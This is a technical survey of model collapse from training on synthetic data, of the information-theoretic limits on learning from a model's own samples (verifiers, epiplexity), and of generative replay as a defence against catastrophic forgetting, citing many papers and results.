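Part of the dispute over collapse is about what the word means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error compared with training on real data alone. Others refer to vanishing variance, the loss of rare data, or the appearance of outputs unlike anything real. Another depends on whether additional data still reduce error at the usual rate.

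In the face experiment with accumulated data, the measured distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues regarded this as collapse because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing. If collapse means a lasting loss of quality or diversity, the models did collapse, but only to a limited extent.

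Shumailov and colleagues proved that the Gaussian's expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting mean causes this, not the lost variance. The proof uses the corrected variance estimate, which divides by n − 1. Under plain maximum likelihood, which divides by n, the expected squared drift of the mean never exceeds σ², so the expected distance stays finite. A definition of collapse based on unlimited error would therefore include only the first case, although the variance vanishes in both.

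Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data after each round, but they still consider the loss of rare data a serious threat. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral. Readers can, however, check their point about definitions against the papers.

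*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) seems to point the other way, since it found harm even when synthetic data made up as little as one part in a thousand. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) adds that larger models tend to amplify the problem. A simple average shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose 0.1% of the data come from a source whose average is wrong by one standard deviation. The overall average is then off by a thousandth of a standard deviation, however large the dataset becomes. With 10,000 samples, random error is ten times as large and hides this fixed error. With more than about a million, the fixed error dominates, and collecting more data in the same proportions brings almost no improvement. This is collapse under the definition based on the value of additional data, and it happens in only one round.

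The favourable results, such as Dey and Donoho's, assume that the generator learned from the real data, so its error shrinks as the real dataset grows. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) give conditions under which maximum likelihood remains consistent in this setting, meaning its estimates approach the truth as the dataset grows. In the example of the contaminated average, the generator's error stays fixed as the dataset grows, so the two conclusions can both be correct. Which one applies to a given model depends on whether its errors come mainly from limited data or from something that more data will not fix, such as low-temperature sampling or a network of the wrong form.

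Evidence from larger-scale training is less clear. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained language models from scratch on different proportions of synthetic text and found that performance fell as the proportion rose. This correlation shows that the synthetic text was less useful for training than the real text it replaced, but not that the damage would grow over further rounds.

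### How much real data is enough

No single ratio of real to generated data is safe in every case. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, looked for a ratio that guarantees stability when new human data arrive in every round. They studied a model that samples from n possible outcomes at any temperature and may have a small persistent training error. An earlier guarantee was based on the Euclidean distance between distributions, which is misleading when there are many outcomes because two distributions that share none of them can be almost zero distance apart. Using a measure without this flaw, Marchi and colleagues found that the guarantee requires far more human data.

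Their condition requires too much human data to be practical. At T = 1, it requires more than 2n² human samples for every generated one, or more than 200 to 1 for a model with only ten outcomes. Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but a model that doesn't meet it won't necessarily collapse. In the cases that Dey and Donoho analysed, error stays limited even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Marchi and colleagues write that preventing collapse requires more human data than earlier work implied, but their proof shows only that their guarantee requires more.

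The source of the data can matter as much as the amount. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, studied groups of models that train on one another's latest outputs. They count a model as collapsed if its error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. A model can remain stable without using real data directly, as long as its data come from a stable source, such as a fixed model that once trained on real data. But a model that uses a stable source can still collapse if it also trains on the output of a collapsing model. For example, if model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on a mixture of A's output and data from a stable source, A's error keeps growing and B collapses too, because A's output remains a fixed share of B's training data.

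When new real data arrive in every round, the best mixture of real and generated data can be calculated for a learner that estimates a simple average. Suppose each round brings equal numbers of real and generated samples, weighted w and 1 − w. Let s be the variance of one batch's average and V the variance of the current estimate. The next estimate has variance w²s + (1 − w)²(V + s), because the generated batch includes both the old model's error and new sampling error. Over many rounds, V settles at s · (w² + (1 − w)²)/(1 − (1 − w)²). This is smallest at w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, a weight that He and colleagues also derived in 2025. V is then 0.618s, compared with 0.667s when the learner weights all samples equally and s when it uses only the newest real data.

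Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulations with Gaussian models. When new real data arrived in every round, the models' quality settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. Adding generated data always seemed to help when sampling was unbiased. When sampling favoured typical examples, a modest amount of generated data helped but a larger amount did harm. The more real data each round contained, the lower the ratio of generated to real data at which the harm began.

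### Where the gain comes from

At the best weight, the learner's error is 38% lower than with the newest real data alone. The extra accuracy comes from earlier real data. The previous model learned from those data, and its samples pass on part of that information, along with added noise. A learner that had stored ten batches of real data and averaged them would have reduced its error by 90%. Generated samples are thus an imperfect substitute for real data that are no longer available.

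If the original real data are still available and no new data arrive, unselected samples offer no such benefit. The factors for accumulation start at 1, for the model trained on real data alone, and only rise from there. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between limiting the damage, so that later models level off at a worse quality than the first, and preventing it, so that they stay at least as good. It reports that, at the time, no method that added synthetic data in a closed loop without outside knowledge had fully prevented the damage.

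These results concern estimation. The coding model that Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained on its own unchecked solutions became more reliable, but a model can do so while moving away from the distribution of real code. Improving an estimate beyond what the real data provide requires further information, such as the judgement of an external verifier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that such verification can prevent collapse and may even lead to improvement.

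## Can a model's own samples contain anything new?

A general argument seems to show that a learner can't gain from its own samples because they can teach it nothing new. The first premise is that a model's samples depend on the world only through the model, so someone who already knows the model completely learns nothing more about the world by reading them. The second is that the model depends on the world only through its training data. If both are true, the samples carry no more information about the world than the data did.

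By the data processing inequality, the premises imply that a model's own samples contain no new information. It doesn't follow that learning from them can't improve the model, and it often does.

### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is the information gained from the result of a fair coin flip. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a witness reports its position correctly 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits about the switch. If a second person retells the report, also with 90% accuracy, the retelling is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A perfect retelling would carry 0.53 bits, and a thousand retellings of the same report could not together carry more than that.

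For the proof, let W be the world, D the data and M the model. The information that D and M together carry about W can be added up in either order:

I(W; D) + I(W; M | D) = I(W; M) + I(W; D | M)

The term I(W; M | D) is the information the model adds about the world when the data is already known. It is zero because the model depends on the world only through the data. The model's information about the world, I(W; M), therefore equals I(W; D) minus I(W; D | M). Since I(W; D | M) is never negative, I(W; M) is at most I(W; D). By the same reasoning, the samples contain at most as much information about the world as the model does. Randomness in training or sampling doesn't change this, provided the random numbers are unrelated to the world.

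Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to repeated rounds. If each model trains only on samples from the model before it, its information about the task cannot rise. They call collapse the predicted outcome, but the inequality alone does not predict it, because it allows the information to stay constant. The loss comes from finite samples and imperfect training, as it did for the Gaussian.

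The inequality also does not directly constrain accuracy. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could work out from a model, which can be very different from how often the model's answers are right.

### What a verifier adds

The first premise is false if a verifier selects the samples and its verdicts depend on the truth, because the selected samples then depend on the world through the verifier as well as through the model. Li and colleagues show that the limit on the new model's information about the world then rises from I(W; D) to I(W; D) + I(W; V | D), where V stands for the verdicts. The added term is the information about the world that the verdicts add to the data.

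Suppose the model gives the acceptable answers a total probability of a, and the verifier discards all the others. Selection then raises the probability of each acceptable answer x from P(x) to P(x)/a. Since every remaining answer's probability grows by the same factor, 1/a, the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is log₂(1/a) bits. Keeping 1 answer in 8 moves the distribution by 3 bits, and keeping 1 in 1,000 moves it by about 10. Each accepted answer takes 1/a attempts on average, so each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts. Selection yields no answers if the model never produces an acceptable one.

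These bits measure how far the distribution moves, not whether it moves towards the truth. A filter that kept only answers beginning with certain letters might also keep 1 in 8, and it would move the distribution by the same 3 bits without making it more accurate. A verifier that is sometimes wrong falls between the two cases.

The verdicts also have to remain independent of the learner. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that had to infer a user's unstated requirements and decide whether responses met them. With each round of training on its own earlier judgements, the judge accepted fewer of the same responses, until it rejected nearly all of them.

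### Improving without new information

A model can make poor use of the information it has, and retraining it on its own outputs can sometimes correct this without adding information. In regression, for example, refitting a model to its own predictions can reduce overfitting. This is like subtracting five from each reading of a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high, which removes the error but adds no information about the temperature.

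Suppose a model answers each of a set of questions correctly with probability 0.4 and gives each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1, so its accuracy is 40%. Training on its own most common answer to each question can raise its accuracy to 100%, even though it already gave that answer the highest probability. The same training would reduce accuracy to zero on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Whether it helps depends on how good the model already is, because nothing in the procedure checks the answers.

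Experiments with unprompted text fit this explanation. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text the models had generated without a prompt, with no verifier or teacher. This training could improve the models, and their own text worked better than text from any other source, including stronger models with different training. If the benefit came from information in the text, the stronger models' text should have worked better. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the training amplifies what a model already knows.

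Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that a model can get worse at predicting real text while becoming a better starting point for other tasks. After they trained GPT-2 on its own unselected samples, its perplexity on web text rose from 24.7 to 26.6. But when they then fine-tuned it on seven language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, it averaged 76.0, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. The evidence for this improvement is weak because about 85% of the gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and the original model's scores on that task had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across three runs.

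If the original data are still available, a learner can also return to them for information it missed the first time. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method in which a model generates new text from existing data and trains on that text, without a stronger teacher. The model can then learn at most what the data contain, which may be much more than the first model extracted.

### Learning from the results of computation

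The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Because the factors follow from the number, being told them provides zero bits of information in the standard sense, but most people would still learn something. Mutual information doesn't reflect this because it doesn't account for the work needed to reach a conclusion.

The same gap affects the argument about verifiers. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, follows fixed and public rules. A learner with those rules and unlimited computation could predict all of Lean's verdicts, so the term I(W; V | D) would be zero. Yet Li and colleagues give proof checkers as one of their leading examples of useful verifiers. The verdicts are new only to a learner that can't work them all out for itself. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* notes that a short program could list every theorem Lean accepts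 by trying all possible strings, so by classical measures the whole collection has very little structure. But a learner with limited computation would need to know a great deal of mathematics to predict what is in it.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, presents the same puzzle. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person. Yet by the standard measures of information, almost everything it learned was already in the rules and the algorithm.

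*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a measure that takes the learner's computing power into account. It is based on describing a dataset in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns probabilities to possible data. The second is the data, encoded so that the more probable they are under the program, the fewer bits they take. The best program is the one that makes the expected total length smallest while running within a given time limit. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and the expected length of the encoded data is their time-bounded entropy.

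Epiplexity thus measures structure, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable. An endlessly repeating sequence has little of either, since a short program predicts it perfectly. Random bits have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a short one that treats every sequence as equally likely. Data have high epiplexity when a long program shortens the encoded data by more than the program's own extra length.

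Searching through all possible programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the training loss. For each token, they subtract the final network's loss from the loss when the network first processes that token, then add up the differences. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the losses on four tokens are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits and the final network's loss is 2 bits on each, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Noise gives a flat curve and therefore no area, while a trivial pattern gives a small area because the loss drops almost at once. The area is large only when the loss falls substantially over many tokens.

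This estimate is not rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the KL divergences between them during training, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods agreed fairly well on which of the datasets tested by Finzi and colleagues had more epiplexity.

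Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure for a learner to find. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. They ran three of the rules for 48 steps and trained networks to predict the last row from the first, measuring the results on a dataset of 100 million tokens. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the networks learned quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. The networks made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. On rule 54 the loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The three programs were almost the same length and ran for the same number of steps, but they produced very different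 amounts of learnable structure.

The structure in rule 54 exists only for a learner that lacks the compute to simulate the automaton. In another experiment, the rule ran for 64 steps, and some networks had to write out every fourth row instead of going straight to the last. Above a certain amount of compute, these networks did better than the others, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. Giving the learner the rule can also make epiplexity drop. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a simulator of market crises can teach a risk model a lot, but that the epiplexity of its output can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code.

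Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. A short program that searches every continuation to the end of the game would play perfect chess, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player without that much time needs a large stock of patterns and judgements, which AlphaZero's training computes. They argue this without measuring AlphaZero's epiplexity. The number of parameters can't replace that measurement, because a network's weights can take up far more space than the information in them.

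### How far epiplexity predicts usefulness

Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure and not its relevance. In their chess experiment, they trained networks on records of games with either the moves or the final position first. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse, and the records with the position first had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the networks trained on those records were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

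Su and colleagues, two of whom helped make the original proposal, describe the link between epiplexity and broader usefulness as largely untested. They trained one small model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average performance on other tasks, but five data points are too few to establish a general rule.

They also rewarded one copy of GPT-2 for generating text that raised a second copy's estimated epiplexity. After training on this text, the second copy averaged 76.7 on the GLUE tasks, versus 76.0 after training on unselected samples. Su and colleagues consider such differences small relative to the variation between runs. When both networks started from random weights, the method brought essentially no gain, which suggests that the benefit depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from real text.

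More computation does not always produce more to learn. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) estimated the epiplexity of problems that language models wrote for other models to solve. Using a larger model to write the problems could reduce their epiplexity. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the solver eventually got worse.

The estimate also depends on how the data are represented. Finzi and colleagues obtained a much higher value for images encoded with a learned set of visual codes than for the same images encoded as pixels. A researcher could therefore make a dataset look richer by trying enough encodings. Epiplexity explains how a learner can gain from computation without new data, but it is not yet a reliable way to choose which samples to train on.

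### What remains out of reach

The original argument still holds for facts that do not follow from the training data. Suppose a model's training data end in March and a town elects a mayor in June. The model can write thousands of reports of the election, and training on them may make it more confident in its top guess, but no amount of retraining or computation will reveal the winner's name. A model also cannot recover a rare event it has lost if its engineers have deleted the original data.

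*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes the conservation of information as a ceiling. Better search or a better representation can help a learner with limited resources use more of the information it has, but cannot raise the ceiling.

A verifier can add information that a model's own samples lack, but only about facts that affect its verdicts. For example, a model cannot deduce a stranger's randomly chosen six-digit door code. If it can try codes on the lock, it will find the right one after about 500,000 attempts on average and gain about 20 bits of information. It will learn nothing about the stranger's name, because the name doesn't affect whether the lock opens.

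## Generative replay: own samples as a memory of earlier tasks

Generative replay uses a model's own samples in place of the data from earlier tasks. It aims only to preserve what the model already knows, which requires no new information, so the data processing inequality is not an obstacle.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network trained on one task and then on another often forgets the first quickly and almost completely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) point out in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* that the same networks can learn many tasks if the examples arrive mixed together, so a lack of capacity is usually not the cause.

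A model with two weights can show the problem. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to give 1 for the input (1, 0), with weights of (1, 0). In a new task, the input (1, 1) should give 0. The model predicts 1, and gradient descent corrects this by lowering both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The model now gives 0 for (1, 1), but its output for (1, 0) has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Weights of (1, −1) would have given both answers correctly, but gradient descent did not reach them because the error on the new data didn't depend on the model's answer for (1, 0).

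Mixing the old examples back into the training data solves this, but they may be unavailable. Privacy rules can forbid storing them, and most companies that publish a language model's weights do not publish the text it was trained on.

### The procedure and its history

Generative replay makes substitutes for the old data in four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the model as it stands after the earlier tasks.
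2. Sample examples from the copy. For a classifier, a separate generator produces the inputs and the frozen classifier labels them.
3. Mix the samples with the new task's data.
4. Train the model on the mixture, then discard the copy and the samples.

The newly trained model becomes the frozen copy for the next task, so each task is one round. In the two-weight model, if the sampled input is (1, 0), the frozen copy labels it 1, and training on both examples gives the weights (1, −1).

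Anthony Robins introduced the idea in 1995 as pseudorehearsal. He fed random inputs to a small network and used its responses as the examples to rehearse. Random inputs can be enough for very simple tasks, such as pairing binary patterns, but they fail for images. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), Shin, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on a series of tasks that used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently each time. Replaying random noise did not reduce forgetting, but replaying images from a generator trained to imitate the earlier data kept accuracy on the old tasks almost intact.

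Shin and colleagues also trained a chain of five digit classifiers, the first on real images and each later one only on images and labels generated by its predecessor. Accuracy on real test images fell from 98.81% for the first classifier to 98.56% for the last. They note that replay with a perfect generator would be equivalent to training on all the real data at once.

Generative replay can work with a poor generator, at least for digits. In one experiment by van de Ven and colleagues, a classifier learned the ten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. Generative replay succeeded, while two methods that penalise changes to important weights failed badly. One replayed image for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay. Shrinking the generator's hidden layers to ten units made its images visibly poor but lowered accuracy only moderately.

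Van de Ven and colleagues suspected that remembering a task is much easier than learning it. To test this, they reset the classifier's weights before each new pair of digits, so that it had to relearn the old digits from the replayed images. Then a few images, or low-quality ones, were no longer enough. In ordinary replay, the weights still hold what the classifier learned about the old digits when training on new ones begins, so the samples only have to preserve that knowledge.

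Language models made the separate generator unnecessary, because the model that answers questions can also write them. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest GPT-2 model to answer questions and also to write complete training examples after a special generation token. The model learned three language tasks one after another, in each of the six possible orders. Plain fine-tuning gave an average score of 39.3 out of 100. Replaying one generated example for every five new ones raised the average to 79.7. Replaying the same number of stored real examples gave 81.0, and learning all three tasks together gave 81.5. Sun and colleagues discarded malformed examples, which made up at most 1% of the samples, but did not otherwise check what the model wrote.

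### Why unselected samples are enough

Replay can do without a verifier because its target is the old model, and the old model's samples describe that target without bias. Write π for the frozen model and θ for the model in training. The KL divergence from π to θ is

KL(π‖θ) = E_π[log π(x)] − E_π[log θ(x)]

where E_π is the average over samples x from π. The first term doesn't involve θ, so training cannot change it. The second term, including its minus sign, is the average loss of the new model on the old model's samples, and maximum likelihood training on those samples lowers exactly this quantity. In expectation, then, training on the samples minimises the divergence from the old model to the new one.

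A model that trains only on unlimited samples from itself keeps its current distribution. This doesn't improve the model, but in replay it counteracts the changes caused by training on new data. Filtering the samples, or drawing them at a temperature other than 1, would change the target distribution.

Replay therefore also preserves the old model's errors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation* that their version of the method cannot recover knowledge the frozen model has already lost.

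The identity holds on average, but a small batch can be far from the average. Suppose again that the old model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the next token and "a" a probability of 0.2, and that the new model still agrees with it exactly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score for "Paris" is the new model's probability for "Paris" minus the target. If the target comes from a sampled token, it is 1 when the sample is "Paris" and 0 when it is "a", so the gradient is −0.2 four times in five and +0.8 the rest of the time. These gradients average zero, but each step still changes the new model even though it already matches the old one. If the target is instead the old model's full distribution, its value for "Paris" is 0.8 and the gradient is zero every time.

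Matching full distributions leaves some randomness, because the text before each token is still sampled. But it leads to the same goal, because, as Li and colleagues show, the per-token divergences, averaged over text sampled from the old model, add up to the divergence for whole texts.

Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of target on the same generated answers. A 219-million-parameter model learned two tasks in sequence, and its final loss averaged 0.237 with full distributions and 0.291 with the generated tokens. Noise may not explain the whole gap. They generated one answer per prompt and used it repeatedly, so the token targets could teach the model that particular wording, while the full distributions also preserved the alternatives.

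### Replay without any stored data

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model's own samples can replace its training data. They added a weighted replay loss to the loss on the new task. The replay loss was either the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence between the full distributions of the frozen model and the new one.

Their smallest experiment used a 2-million-parameter model that learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the next one began. With replay, the frozen copy wrote examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, and the model no longer forgot them. These examples looked exactly like the original training data, which is much easier to achieve for short strings of digits than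 for ordinary text.

Marek and colleagues next trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text and then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Plain fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of mathematics but worsened its predictions of web text. Replay with the KL loss reduced this forgetting the most, and the model's own samples worked as well as real web text. Replay with the next-token loss reduced it almost as much. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, the model learned less of the mathematics than with plain fine-tuning and still forgot more.

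Instruction-trained models are harder to sample from. They reliably answer a user's prompts but often cannot produce the prompts themselves, and nobody has a list of prompts that covers everything such a model has learned. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta, only the token that marks the start of a text, it generated text resembling its original training data, including the title of a clinical trial, an account of the origins of Cinderella and some Python code.

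They used these samples while fine-tuning the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The KL loss on the model's own samples almost eliminated this drop. Because the benchmarks test knowledge, the result does not show that the model still followed instructions as well as before.

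Meta has not released Llama's training data, so for comparison Marek and colleagues replayed text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. With the KL loss, this text protected Llama against forgetting as well as Llama's own samples did. With the next-token loss, it caused more forgetting than training without replay.

This follows from the identity, because the next-token loss pulls a model towards whatever distribution produced the text. Text from the frozen model pulls it towards its old behaviour, while the OLMo text pulls it towards a third distribution that is neither its old one nor the new task. The KL loss uses the text only as contexts in which to compare the two models, so the frozen model supplies the targets whichever text is used.

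Replay also made training faster. A low learning rate reduces forgetting even without replay, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new task. In tests on small models trained on English and then Spanish, replay allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

### The capacity limit

Replay can only preserve old knowledge if the network also has room for the new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a 6-million-parameter model. They trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of English, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish with KL replay. Every improvement in Spanish made the model worse at English, and the replay coefficient only determined how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. A model trained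 on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

Increasing the replay coefficient did not help the saturated models. With strong replay, they kept their English but failed to reach the target loss on Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data. They reached it with weak replay but forgot a great deal of English.

This is compatible with van de Ven and colleagues' observation that catastrophic forgetting does not come from limited capacity. A network with spare capacity still forgets, as the two-weight model did, if its training includes nothing about the old tasks. Replay can prevent that kind of forgetting, but limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting that remains even with perfect replay. This minimum may matter in practice, since developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.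 In Marek and colleagues' comparisons, though, adding replay reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did.

Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. Only the Verilog test used a model with a billion parameters, so the evidence that replay nearly eliminates forgetting is strongest for small models over one round.

### Choosing what to replay

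Sampling from a start token yields the model's typical outputs, which may rarely show a valuable skill. Several papers from 2026 try to direct replay towards what the model is most at risk of forgetting.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, described four familiar benchmarks to a frozen model, including school mathematics and general knowledge, and had it write questions and answers of each kind. They then trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on this generated material together with 1,024 medical exam questions. They tested for forgetting on four other benchmarks not used for the replay.

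Average accuracy can hide losses, so they measured the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct. In one experiment without replay, the 4-billion-parameter model went from right to wrong on 3.56% of the answers and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so its average barely moved. With all four kinds of replay, the three models, from smallest to largest, kept 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% of their correct answers, which was 3.0 to 4.4 points more than with the better of two fixed pairs. Breadth also mattered when the new task was classifying the stance of a text. Replaying a single kind of old task left accuracy on the other benchmarks 3.99 points lower than before training, hardly better than the 4.34-point drop without replay.

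A model may also be able to choose its own replay. When there was room for only two of the four kinds of replay, the 4-billion-parameter model chose two after seeing information about the medical task. It kept 95.7% of its correct answers, compared with 92.9% when the two were chosen at random. The smaller models gained nothing by choosing. There were only six possible pairs, so this is a narrow test of judgement.

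When the number of training examples is fixed, replay leaves fewer for the new task. Cho and colleagues used replay for 59 of 256 training examples, which reduced the largest drop on the other benchmarks from 1.56 points to 0.68 but also reduced the gain on the medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49. Some of the protection may have come from training on fewer medical questions rather than from replay itself.

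Another approach varies the amount of replay during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) increases it when the model's loss on replay data rises above the original model's. The method can respond only to forgetting that shows up in the replay data, so it does not protect skills missing from those data.

The new data can also guide the choice of what to replay. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) prompt the frozen model with the passages that most influence the model's attention, so that the replay covers old facts connected with the new ones. Their analysis of a simplified one-layer model gives a reason to prefer replay over penalties on weight changes. The penalties change how fast the model approaches its final state, whereas replay changes the final state.

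Li and colleagues store a small set of old prompts and discard the answers. Before each new task, the frozen model answers the prompts again, and the model in training learns to match its full output distributions. Storing real prompts gives up part of replay's convenience. With 64 prompts for each old task, a model that learned four small sets of facts finished with an average loss of 1.11, compared with 2.93 without protection and 0.81 when it learned all four together.

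Low loss did not always mean correct answers. When Li and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics problems, two language models kept the right answer format after learning later tasks. But the method's effect on correct answers varied between runs for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model retained fewer correct answers.

### Error build-up across many tasks

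During the second task, replay samples come from a model that learned the first task from real data. By the tenth task, they come from a model that learned the first task from generated samples, as did most of the models before it. Each later model learns the first task only from its predecessor's samples, which is the replacement procedure that can end in collapse.

A model can also forget an old task simply because its samples include fewer and fewer examples of it. Suppose all tasks are the same size, the model generates one replayed example for every five new ones, and it reproduces its training mixture exactly. Replay then makes up a sixth of the training data. All the replayed examples come from the first task while the model learns the second, but only a sixth of them do while it learns the third. Sun and colleagues prevented this by giving each task its own generation token, which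 let them generate the same number of examples for every earlier task.

| Task being learned | First task's share with one shared token | First task's share with a token per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

On a sequence of five tasks, the separate tokens raised the average score from 73.1 to 74.3, compared with 76.0 for stored real examples. The tokens made no real difference with three tasks.

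Sample quality is harder to preserve. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2023) trained a diffusion model on pictures of clothing, two classes at a time over five tasks. To save computation, the frozen model from the previous task generated replay images in only two denoising steps, which left them blurry. Each new model learned to reproduce this blur and added more. By the end, the images had lost most of their detail, and their Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 211.8.

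When the new model instead matched the frozen model's predictions at every level of noise, the distance fell to 23.5. Generating the replay images took no more computation than before, so most of the damage came from treating them as the correct answer. Standard replay improved with 100 denoising steps but still did worse than matching. Even matching predictions on pure noise, with no replay images at all, did better than standard replay. Matching did not solve the problem for more complex pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a classifier that used the improved generator for replay reached 31% accuracy, compared with 77% for one trained on all the real data.

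Other studies also found problems with generative replay on photographs. Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning*, found it the best of several strategies for simple images but unstable on CIFAR-10. Van de Ven and colleagues tested standard replay on 100 classes of photographs and found that it did worse than no protection against forgetting, even when the classifier only had to choose among the ten classes of a known task. Replay became useful again when they replayed the network's internal representations instead of pixels, used full probability distributions as targets, and made some other changes.

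There is also evidence that errors need not keep growing. *t-DGR* (2024) used a diffusion model to replay movement data over a sequence of ten robot-control tasks. The quality of its samples of old tasks fell, but not enough to affect the robot's success rate, and it recovered at the next task after dips at the fifth and seventh. Movement data have far fewer dimensions than photographs, which may make them easier to copy repeatedly.

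Long task sequences are harder for generative replay. Van de Ven and colleagues extended the shuffled-digit test to 100 tasks, and the accuracy of standard replay fell rapidly after about 15. Their modified version, combined with a penalty on changes to important weights, averaged about 90% accuracy after all 100. The generator had to imitate a new and unrelated set of images for each task, so its limited capacity may have contributed to the decline of standard replay.

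Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, ran a test of similar length in which language models had to memorise 100 sets of questions and answers. With plain fine-tuning, the models could answer 1.2% of the questions at the end. Replay was among the single methods tested, and the best of these kept 4.2% to 12.5%, depending on the dataset. The best combinations kept 23% to 55%, and all of them used replay with a form of LoRA that merges each task's changes into the main weights before starting afresh.

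The low figures may be due less to copying errors than to how few facts were replayed. Before each task, the frozen model generated 300 sequences to represent everything it had learned so far, which by the last task was 9,900 facts in two of the three datasets. Even if the model produced every fact equally often, any one of them would have had only a 3% chance of appearing. Replaying other facts does little to protect an arbitrary fact, whereas replaying a picture of a seven helps preserve the ability to recognise all sevens.

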